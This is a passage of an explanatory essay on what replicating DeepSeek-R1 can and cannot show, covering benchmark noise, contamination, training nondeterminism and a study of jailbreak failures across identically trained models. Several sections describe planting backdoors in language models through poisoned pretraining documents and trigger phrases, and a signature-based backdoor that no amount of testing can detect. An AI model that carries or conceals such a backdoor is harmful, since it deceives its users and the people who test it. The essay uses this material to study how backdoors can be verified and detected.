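There have been exceptions, and in each case at least one of the barriers was much lower.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 but kept its weights private and sold access through an online service. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size built to match GPT-3's performance. The main benefit of repeating the work was that researchers got a large model whose weights they could study. A second V3-Base would not add this benefit, because researchers can already download the original. Meta had the money and the hardware, including 992 A100 chips for this run, but OpenAI had described GPT-3's data only in outline, so Meta assembled a different corpus from public sources. Meta, which also published its logbook, had to restart the run manually at least 35 times in about two months because of hardware failures.

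OpenLLaMA followed in 2023. Meta had released its LLaMA models to approved researchers under a licence that ruled out commercial use, so companies stood to benefit from a rebuilt version under a permissive licence. Meta had also named the sources of LLaMA's training text and the proportion from each. Together, an American AI company, led a project that used this description to build RedPajama, a public dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu at the University of California, Berkeley, then trained OpenLLaMA on a trillion of them, using LLaMA's published settings. They kept the cost down by building only smaller versions, with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, and Google provided some of the computing.

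OpenLLaMA scored about as well as LLaMA on many tests, but it was not a copy. For example, its first version merged repeated spaces before processing text, which made it unsuitable for writing code. The same approach would be harder with Meta's later models because, as Islam and Zaman found, the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had no comparable breakdown of training data by named source.

GPT-2 is now the easiest well-known model to rebuild. When OpenAI introduced it in 2019, the company withheld the training text and, at first, the largest version, which has about 1.5 billion weights. But OpenAI explained that it had collected the text from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so other people could collect a similar set. That summer, before OpenAI released the largest version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, built their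 own with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

Training a model like GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of GPT-2's size in 24 hours on eight H100 chips for $672. By early 2026 he had reduced the cost of matching GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks to about $73. Faster chips, better software and well-filtered public text made this possible. However, these later projects used different text from OpenAI's, and the $73 model also had a different design, so they can't verify the weights OpenAI released.

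### The untested base model

A team that skips pretraining leaves out about 95 percent of the chip time that went into R1. Skipping it is often sensible. If two teams apply different post-training methods to the same base model, they can attribute more of the difference in results to the methods, as in ByteDance's comparison with DeepSeek. Starting from V3-Base would replicate R1 more closely, but DeepSeek needed 512 chips to train a model that large, and many replicators work with models of 7 or 32 billion weights.

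Borrowing a base model means taking it on trust. Suppose someone had slipped documents into V3's pretraining text that taught it to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appeared. R1 could still have that backdoor even if DeepSeek carried out R1's post-training exactly as it described.

A replica built from V3-Base could have the same backdoor, because it would start with the same weights. The original and the replica would behave alike on ordinary tests, and perhaps even on a test that included the trigger, so their agreement would be false reassurance. A replica built from Qwen2.5 would lack this backdoor, but its good behaviour would be no evidence about R1, because the replicators would not have repeated the part of the training where the problem arose. The replica would also inherit whatever Alibaba's pretraining had put into Qwen. Running R1 and this replica on the trigger phrase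 might expose the backdoor, if a tester happened to try it.

Post-training might weaken behaviour that a model learned in pretraining, but it adjusts the existing weights instead of starting from random ones. Islam and Zaman cite experiments in which some effects of the age, composition and filtering of pretraining text persisted after fine-tuning. Those were ordinary effects on performance, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors, but they make it unsafe to assume that later training would fix a compromised base model.

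A new pretraining run by the same developer may not remove the problem either. DeepSeek built V4's corpus on top of V3's. If V3's corpus contained planted documents and DeepSeek's newer filters missed them, V4 could have learned from them too, even though its weights were trained from scratch.

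## What matching benchmark scores can and cannot show

When a replica scores about as well as the original, that is evidence that following the published description can produce the published ability. ByteDance's team and the Open-Reasoner-Zero team had to fill in details that DeepSeek had left out, but both beat DeepSeek's own run on Qwen2.5-32B, which would be hard to explain if this kind of reinforcement learning did not work.

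Whether DeepSeek trained R1 that way, and only that way, is a separate matter. The argument over OpenAI's outputs is a good test case.

### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

DeepSeek's denial to the *Nature* referees covered R1's post-training, but the company was more guarded about pretraining. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, it wrote that some web pages in V3-Base's training text contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. It added that it had not intentionally included synthetic text from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining.

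Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that this rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That may be true, but publications rarely establish what a private dataset contained. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic of the *Nature* paper compares the missing data to unnamed reagents in a chemistry experiment.

Lewis Tunstall inferred from the replications that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's outputs. This inference is reasonable, and it somewhat weakens the suspicion that DeepSeek used those outputs, because R1's scores can be explained without them. If competent teams had kept failing until they added text from OpenAI's models, R1's scores would have been evidence that DeepSeek had used such text.

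But DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's outputs without needing them. It may have wanted to save time, or it may have collected them before it knew how well reinforcement learning would work.

The replications also did not test the part of DeepSeek's reply that concerned pretraining. Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the *Nature* referees, pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes guesses right. V3-Base guessed well, and pages written by OpenAI's models may have contributed to that. The replicators mostly started from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had also pretrained on web text, so they did not show that the method works from a base model that was never trained on such pages.

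More recent American accusations concern newer models. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to extract outputs for R1's successors, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), linked a DeepSeek model from October 2026 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A habit of distilling would make the suspicion about R1 more plausible, but these reports concern other models, and replicating R1 provides no evidence for or against them.

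### How close the match was

The cleanest comparison between a replica and an original is between OpenR1-Distill-7B and DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Hugging Face tested both on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
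| GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science questions) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming problems) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The replica is slightly ahead on three benchmarks and 4.5 points behind on MATH-500. Judging these gaps requires knowing how much a single model's score varies between measurements. Several groups have tested DeepSeek's released weights. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, ran them twice with identical settings. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, included them in a re-examination of many reasoning models. All the rows below describe these same weights.

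| Measurement of DeepSeek's 7B file | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's reported score | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| Hugging Face, when comparing it with the replica | 51.3 | 93.5 |
| Hugging Face, when checking DeepSeek's results | 50.8 | 94.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, first run | 54.4 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, identical second run | 55.8 | – |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 52.3 | 94.1 |

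The file's AIME scores range over 5 points. Hugging Face's two measurements are 4.2 and 4.7 points below DeepSeek's, about three times the 1.4-point gap between replica and original. Zhu and colleagues also got a 1.4-point difference when they tested one file twice.

Part of the variation is sampling noise. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. AIME has 30 problems, and each is worth 3.3 points. If a model had an even chance on every problem, the standard deviation of its score over single attempts would be

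√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091, or 9.1 points

In practice it is lower, because a model solves some problems nearly always and others almost never. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 6.3 points for DeepSeek's file. Testers reduce the noise by averaging k attempts at each problem, which divides it by √k. Hugging Face used 64 attempts on AIME, so the noise in each of its averages should be about

6.3 / √64 ≈ 0.8 points

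and the noise in the difference between two such averages about 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.1 points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.4.

The disagreement with DeepSeek's own figure is harder to explain. Hugging Face attributes it to the number of attempts, since the R1 paper gives a range of 4 to 64 but not the number used for each benchmark. With 4 attempts, the noise in DeepSeek's average would be about 3 points, and the disagreement would be unremarkable. With 64, the disagreement would be about four times the expected noise, which would probably mean the test conditions differed.

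Differences in how a benchmark is run can change a score by several points. Zhu and colleagues found that scores moved by up to 3.9 points depending on which public copy of the AIME problems they used, because the copies treat diagrams differently. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran DeepSeek's 7B file on five computing clusters with different hardware, and its AIME score varied by up to 6 points. On GPQA Diamond, Zhu and colleagues mostly saw changes of more than 5 points when they moved the correct option from first place to another position.

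So the AIME scores are compatible with the two models being equally good, or with either being a couple of points better, because a test this noisy would often fail to detect a difference that small.

The 4.5-point gap on MATH-500 is probably real. With 500 problems and four attempts at each, sampling noise in the difference is at most about 0.9 points. Every score in the table for DeepSeek's released weights is also well above the replica's 89.0. The method behind the distilled models clearly works with Hugging Face's data, but something about DeepSeek's data or settings gave a better result on these problems.

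Noise of this size also affects claims that a new model has improved on DeepSeek's. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that other teams had built by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-weight model. The OpenRS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several benchmarks for its family of models, but in the retest the gains were not statistically significant. Of the retested models, only DeepScaleR was robustly better across the benchmarks.

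### Questions the models had already seen

More attempts reduce sampling noise but not *contamination*, which occurs when the training text includes test questions or their answers. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether models had memorized test questions by giving them only the beginning of each one. One MATH-500 problem starts "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From these words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem exactly, including the number 2²⁴, and then solved it. A model that had never seen the problem could hardly have guessed that number.

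The researchers repeated the test across whole benchmarks. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time. Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, did so 3.8 percent of the time. The Qwen model's rate was 20 percent on AIME 2024 and zero on two sets of newer problems, AIME 2025 and a recent version of LiveMathBench.

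DeepSeek and Hugging Face both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If that model had memorised some of the benchmark answers, both models trained from it could recall them, and their scores would agree partly for that reason. The agreement would then be evidence about Alibaba's pretraining text.

Benchmark questions in the replicators' own training data can also inflate their scores. Zhang and colleagues surveyed R1 replications and found that, among projects that trained on worked examples, only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly reported properly removing benchmark questions from their data. The Light-R1 team had noticed that several public datasets, including one from Open-R1, contained part of MATH-500. If the training data for OpenR1-Distill-7B also contained such questions, its MATH-500 score of 89.0 may be inflated, and the true gap between it and DeepSeek's model may be wider.

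Testing on newer problems partly guards against memorisation. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepSeek's 7B model scored 52.3 on AIME 2024 and 39.0 on AIME 2025. The later problems may be harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the model had memorised the earlier ones. But if two models' scores still match on problems written after their training, the match is more likely to reflect similar abilities.

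### Gains that come from the base model

In a replication, a base model's existing habits and half-developed skills can also make the training method look better than it is. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under different reward rules. One run rewarded correct answers, another rewarded only particular wrong answers, and a third rewarded each attempt with probability one half, regardless of its content.

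| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points | Gain on AIME 2024, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the MATH-500 gain. The same rewards brought little improvement to Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

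In the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to a bias in GRPO. Random rewards raise a token's probability about as often as they lower it, but the changes don't cancel. GRPO limits how much a token's probability can grow, and this limit, which ByteDance had raised, mainly holds back unlikely tokens. On balance, training strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

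Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its working, even though no software runs the code. Before training, 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers included code, and 60.9 percent of those were right, compared with 28.0 percent of the rest. After training, the share of answers with code was about 90 percent or higher. This increase can't fully explain the gain from training with random rewards. If every answer had included code and the accuracy of such answers had stayed the same, the overall score would have risen by only 11.5 points, about half of that gain.

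Researchers disagree about the remainder. Wu and colleagues attribute it to contamination, arguing that training helped the model recall answers it had memorised. When they repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Chen et al. (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many reported gains depend on a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat format, which base models had not learned to use, substantially lowered the Qwen base models' starting scores, so part of the apparent improvement came from the model getting used to the format.

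These explanations can all be partly right, and under any of them a large gain on a Qwen model can come mostly from Qwen itself. In a more recent experiment that fits this view, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the token chosen by its reinforcement-trained version wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 percent.

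The useful figure for assessing a replication is how much more the real method improves a base model than a meaningless one does. On MATH-500, the real method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points and the meaningless one raised it by 21.4, a difference of 7.7 points. Reporting only the 29.1-point gain makes the recipe look better than it is.

The method still passes the harder tests. Training with correct rewards improved results on Wu and colleagues' new problems, while training with random rewards did not. SimpleRL-Zoo found gains in other models as well as Qwen. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the 7-billion-weight version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, it scored 15.7 on AIME 2025, while its Qwen base scored 0. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's published approach teaches mathematical reasoning, though it contributes less of that ability than the headline scores suggest.

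### Why the scores hardly bear on backdoors

All these difficulties concern ability, which benchmarks measure imperfectly. A backdoor is a different kind of problem because it has no effect on questions that don't contain its trigger. If a fraction f of the test questions contain the trigger, the backdoor can change the score by at most 100 × f points. Normally, none of the 500 problems in MATH-500 would contain it, and the score wouldn't change. Even if one happened to, the score could change by at most 0.2 points, well below the noise.

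An attacker also doesn't have to damage the rest of the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights and mixed a small number of poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but the attack failed with 100.

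The number of planted documents needed stayed nearly constant as the models and their training sets grew. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. So little text is unlikely to lower an average score noticeably. If the same number were enough for a model like V3-Base, the planted text would make up about one token in 35 million. That is an extrapolation, since V3 is far larger than any model in the experiment and has a different design.

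The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, because it is easy to measure. In a second set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples. The models still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced by a very similar phrase.

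The last detail makes a trigger hard to find by trial and error, because a near miss doesn't show testers that they are close. If the trigger were a string of eight random lower-case letters, there would be 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities, and trying them all at a million a day would take more than 500 years. Some triggers would be much easier to find, such as the name of a country or a well-known company. Testers can and should try those, but a standard mathematics benchmark doesn't test for them.

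### When no test of the answers would help

A comparison of two models' answers, however thorough, can miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company gives the bank an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

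The construction uses a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company starts from an ordinary classifier h and builds a second one, h̃, that works as follows:

1. It checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest.
2. If the signature is not valid, it gives the same answer as h.
3. If the signature is valid, it gives the answer the attacker wants.

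A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which h and h̃ differ. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient procedure can do that, however many inputs the tester tries.

The tester in this theorem has a great advantage over anyone with a replica, because they can query the clean version of the same model, where a single difference would expose the tampering. A replica of R1 is a different model and answers many harmless questions differently from R1, so a suspicious difference would be hard to pick out.

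The result assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester sees only the model's answers. The second assumption holds for benchmarks, but someone with an open-weight model can also inspect its weights and might notice the machinery that checks signatures.

In Goldwasser and colleagues' second result, inspection also fails, even if the inspector has the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof applies to two simple kinds of model built on random features, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden structure in random data, are too hard to solve efficiently. It does not cover large language models, so it doesn't show that inspecting R1 would be futile. The first result shows that no number of matching answers can rule out a backdoor by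 itself.

### How far a match should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a probability on new evidence, makes the weakness of a match easy to see. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2 percent chance that an original has a backdoor. Then an outside team builds a replica, and the two models' scores match. If the original is clean, the chance of a match was 0.90, since replications sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. If it has a backdoor, the chance was 0.89, because planting it might have slightly affected the original's score. Then

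P(backdoor | match) = (0.02 × 0.89) / (0.02 × 0.89 + 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.0178 / 0.8998 ≈ 0.0198

The company's estimate should fall only from 2 percent to about 1.98 percent, because the ratio between the two figures is nearly 1. Changing the 0.90 to 0.50 or 0.99 would make little difference as long as the other figure stayed close to it. A more suspicious company that started at 20 percent would end at 19.8 percent.

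More replicas would not help much. If ten teams each produced a match, and each match were independent evidence, the 2 percent would fall to about 1.8. The actual drop would be smaller, because all ten comparisons would use the same scores from the original.

If the original passed a test that exposes half of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the company's estimate of the chance of a backdoor would fall from 2 percent to about 1 percent. But such a test would have to include the trigger, or detect the backdoor some other way, in half of the cases where a backdoor exists.

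## Why the same recipe yields different models

Even if DeepSeek published everything it had withheld, and another lab repeated R1's training from the first step on the same kind of chips, that lab would almost certainly end up with different weights. Several parts of the training involve randomness, and tiny rounding errors in the chips' arithmetic can be enough to make two runs diverge.

### Where the differences come from

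A model's weights start as random numbers. They have to differ because units that started with identical weights would receive identical updates and never learn different things. Two runs that start with different weights usually end with different weights.

The training software also shuffles the documents into a random order and feeds them to the model in batches. The correction from each batch depends on the weights that earlier batches produced, so a different order leads to different corrections. Reinforcement learning adds more randomness because the software randomly samples each token in the model's attempts.

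Developers can repeat these random choices by fixing the *seed*, the number from which the software computes them. But Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip each produce different random numbers from the same seed.

Rounding causes differences even when the random choices match. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. From there up to twice that number, it can represent only the even ones. The result of adding 1 twice then depends on the order of the additions:

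(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the first line, the first addition should give 16,777,217, which the format can't represent. That number lies halfway between two even numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 16,777,216. The second 1 is lost in the same way. In the second line, 1 + 1 makes 2, which brings the total to 16,777,218, a number the format can represent exactly.

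Longer sums have more possible results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a test with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different answers.

Training a model consists largely of such sums. The correction to a single weight combines contributions from many tokens, and a chip splits the work among thousands of parallel lanes and then adds the results. If the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first, the result can change between two runs on the same machine. According to Thinking Machines, most operations in a language model can avoid this with little loss of speed. The one common exception is the training step that computes corrections for attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another.

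Changing the hardware causes further differences. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that Nvidia's software adds numbers in different orders on different chip generations, and that the chips' matrix units also round differently. This is why Donaghy and colleagues distinguish a *deterministic* computation, which gives the same result every time on one machine, from a *bitwise reproducible* one, which also gives the same bits on different hardware. Engineers can make training deterministic by forcing a fixed order, though this usually slows it down. DeepSeek did this for V4, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

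### How a rounding error grows

An error in the last digit of one weight matters because it grows during training. Each correction depends on the current weights, so a slightly different weight leads to slightly different corrections throughout the network, which in turn change later corrections.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) twice trained a small network to sort photographs into ten categories. The runs were identical except that in the second they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the 32-bit format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training images, 2.33 points after two passes, and 10.42 points after three.

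By the end of training, both networks were about 90 percent accurate. In a larger experiment, Summers and Dinneen trained three sets of 100 copies. Only the starting weights varied in the first set, only the data order in the second, and only the low-level rounding in the third. Within each set, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 points, and any two copies disagreed on about 10.6 percent of the test images. Two networks that are each wrong about 10 percent of the time can disagree on at most about 20 percent of images, so the copies made many different mistakes despite their very similar scores.

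Rounding alone mattered as much as a new set of starting weights. Summers and Dinneen's explanation is that training amplifies any difference to about the same size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a result consistent with this for small language models of 300 million weights. The standard deviation of their final prediction error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects had combined like independent errors, the last figure would have been about 0.0105, though these estimates are rough because each setting had only five models.

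The effect of a disturbance depends on when it occurs and how long it lasts. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image network at various points in training, altered one copy slightly, and then trained both with the same data order and no other randomness. Altering a single weight at the start reliably led the copies to different solutions, but small changes had much less effect just 0.5 percent of the way through training. Summers and Dinneen found nearly as much variation in accuracy when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes. The results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end, as rounding errors do in an ordinary training run.

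In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models of 1 billion weights drift apart when several runs start from the same weights, with the same seed, code and settings. After the first step, almost every block of weights differed, by about 2.5 parts per million overall. After 100 steps, the difference had grown more than 7,000-fold, to about 2 percent. By step 2,500, two full runs on the same type of chip were 85 percent as far apart as runs with different seeds. By the end, at step 69,369, they were 93.5 percent as far apart.

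Even a rerun with the developer's own data and code would not normally reproduce the released weights. Comparing the two sets of weights number by number can verify a release only if the developer controlled the arithmetic during the original run.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

Average scores vary much less than weights. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues pretrained ten models of 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, the models averaged 70.08 percent with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Scores varied more on short tests. For example, on a set of 164 programming problems, the models averaged 11.89 percent with a standard deviation of 1.11 points.

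More recent studies have mostly used smaller models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes the results as broadly stable, with a few identifiable outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared two training methods in models of 3 billion weights, using three seeds for each. The main result did not depend on the seed, but a smaller effect on verbatim recall reversed with one of the three seeds.

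A replica that follows the recipe closely should have benchmark scores close to the original's, but it may still behave differently in ways the benchmarks don't measure. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave an early general account of why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on test data resembling the training data. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same way, because 3 and 7 solve it as well as 5 and 5 do. Where the training data allow several behaviours, an arbitrary choice such as the seed can determine which one a model learns.

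D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image models that differed only in their random seeds. The models averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

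They found something similar in BERT, an early language model from Google. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models were between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate, but some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's stereotyping and American employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to be alike in this, so random differences from pretraining had persisted through fine-tuning.

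A planted backdoor is different, because the planted examples do determine what the model should do after the trigger. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, models of every size tested learned the planted behaviour once there were enough examples. A model retrained on the same poisoned data would therefore probably have the same backdoor as the original, though its accidental weaknesses could differ.

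### Which prompts defeat the safety training

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues asked whether identically trained language models would fail on the same *jailbreaks*, inputs meant to make a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. To find out, they needed many models with a known and partly shared history.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a collection of models from the American research institute Ai2. It covers 25 *data recipes*, each a body of pretraining text with its own sources, filtering and mixture. Ai2 had trained three models of 1 billion weights on each recipe, changing only the pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same safety post-training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

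Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million responses across all models. WildGuard, a language model used as an automatic judge, labelled each response as a refusal or not. If a model failed to refuse in 5 of its 20 responses to a prompt, its failure rate on that prompt was 25 percent. The researchers then calculated the correlation between two models' failure rates across all the prompts.

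With only 20 responses per prompt, two identical models would have slightly different measured rates. To allow for this, the researchers divided the measured correlation r by a term for each model's reliability ρ, which is how well a model's results would correlate with a repeat of the same test:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

For the models whose reliability they report, ρ was around 0.945. A measured correlation of 0.93 would then become 0.93 / 0.945 ≈ 0.984.

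| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation of failure rates |
| --- | --- |
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

The figure for separate runs with the same seed comes from a single data recipe. That recipe's figure with different seeds was 0.814. The other rows are averages over all 25 recipes.

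Models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts. Repeating pretraining with a new seed lowered the correlation between models' failures by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three average correlations ranked in the same order for every data recipe.

Sharing a seed does little to make two models fail on the same prompts. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of Ai2's models twice more from its own seed, starting from identical weights. The correlation between these two reruns was still only 0.851, even though they also used the same type of chip. In other experiments, two runs shared only their starting weights or only their data order, and neither raised the correlation detectably. Two models fail on the same prompts mostly because they come from the same run and share its accumulated rounding errors.

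Even 0.779 is a high correlation, because some prompts are hard for all these models and others are easy. When the researchers removed the overall difficulty of the prompts' components for a subset of prompts, the gap between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

Someone testing a replica needs to know whether a failure found there would also occur in the original. The researchers looked at prompts on which one model failed at least nine times in ten. A second model also failed that often on 75.0 percent of these prompts if it came from the same pretraining run, 60.9 percent if it came from another run on the same data, and 58.7 percent if it was trained on different data. Among models from separate runs, using the same data therefore raised the share by only 2.2 points.

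The 10 percent of prompts that worked best against one model worked about 93 percent as often against a model from another run on the same data. A failure in a replica is therefore a good reason to test the original for the same failure, but a refusal by the replica is weaker evidence that the original would refuse.

### How often models fail

The data recipe matters much more for how often a model fails overall. Chang and colleagues attributed 49 percent of the variation in average failure rates to the data recipe, 32 percent to the particular pretraining run, and 19 percent to the order of the post-training examples. These shares are uncertain, and the 95 percent interval for the data recipe runs from 12 to 70 percent.

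A replica made from the same recipe is thus informative about the original's average failure rate, and much less so about which inputs cause the failures. Even the average is only a rough guide. A single model's rate typically differed from the mean for its data recipe by 3.44 percentage points, so two separately trained models would typically differ by about

3.44 × √2 ≈ 4.9 points

When the researchers compared two data recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4 percent of the time.

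The pattern of failures is distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run. For each of the 75 runs, the researchers took one post-trained model as a reference and tried to match the other to it by failure rates alone. They found the right run all 75 times. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still succeeded 98 percent of the time on average. Identifying the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run was much harder. They succeeded for 24 of 50 models, against 2 expected by chance. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar effect in ordinary text, where models that differed only in their seeds could be told apart by their writing, though less easily as training went on.

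The R1 replicas surveyed by Zhang and colleagues have less in common with R1 than most of the pairs studied by Chang and colleagues have with each other. None of the replicas started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they don't share R1's pretraining run or, as far as anyone outside DeepSeek knows, its pretraining data. Their post-training also differed from R1's, whereas Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the post-training examples. Chang and colleagues did not test whether they could still recognise a run after a different kind of fine-tuning, which also limits their identification result.

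### How far the result reaches

All the models in the study belong to one family, and none has more than 1 billion weights. Chang and colleagues tested three sizes with one data recipe, and the gap between sharing a run and sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and R1 has hundreds of times as many weights as the largest of them. The result doesn't seem to depend on one set of safety examples, because replacing them left the gap almost unchanged for the data recipe the researchers tried.

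The judge, WildGuard, is a more serious weakness. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of responses by hand and agreed with only about 53 percent of the failures WildGuard had marked, though it missed very few real failures. Correcting for these errors lowers the models' average failure rate from 52.8 to 27.8 percent.

These errors could also exaggerate the main result. Models from the same run often give nearly identical responses, so the judge may mislabel both in the same way and make the models seem more alike than they are. To check, the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's labels. The uncorrected correlation was higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs on the same data, by 0.156 using the researchers' labels (with a wide 95 percent interval, 0.036 to 0.294) and by 0.203 using the judge's. The judge's errors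 may therefore have widened the gap, but they probably don't account for all of it.

A similar study of larger models would be expensive because it would require several complete pretraining runs on the same data. According to Chang and colleagues, each of the ten 7-billion-weight runs by Madaan and colleagues took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours. Those models also had no safety training, so they could not be used to test it.

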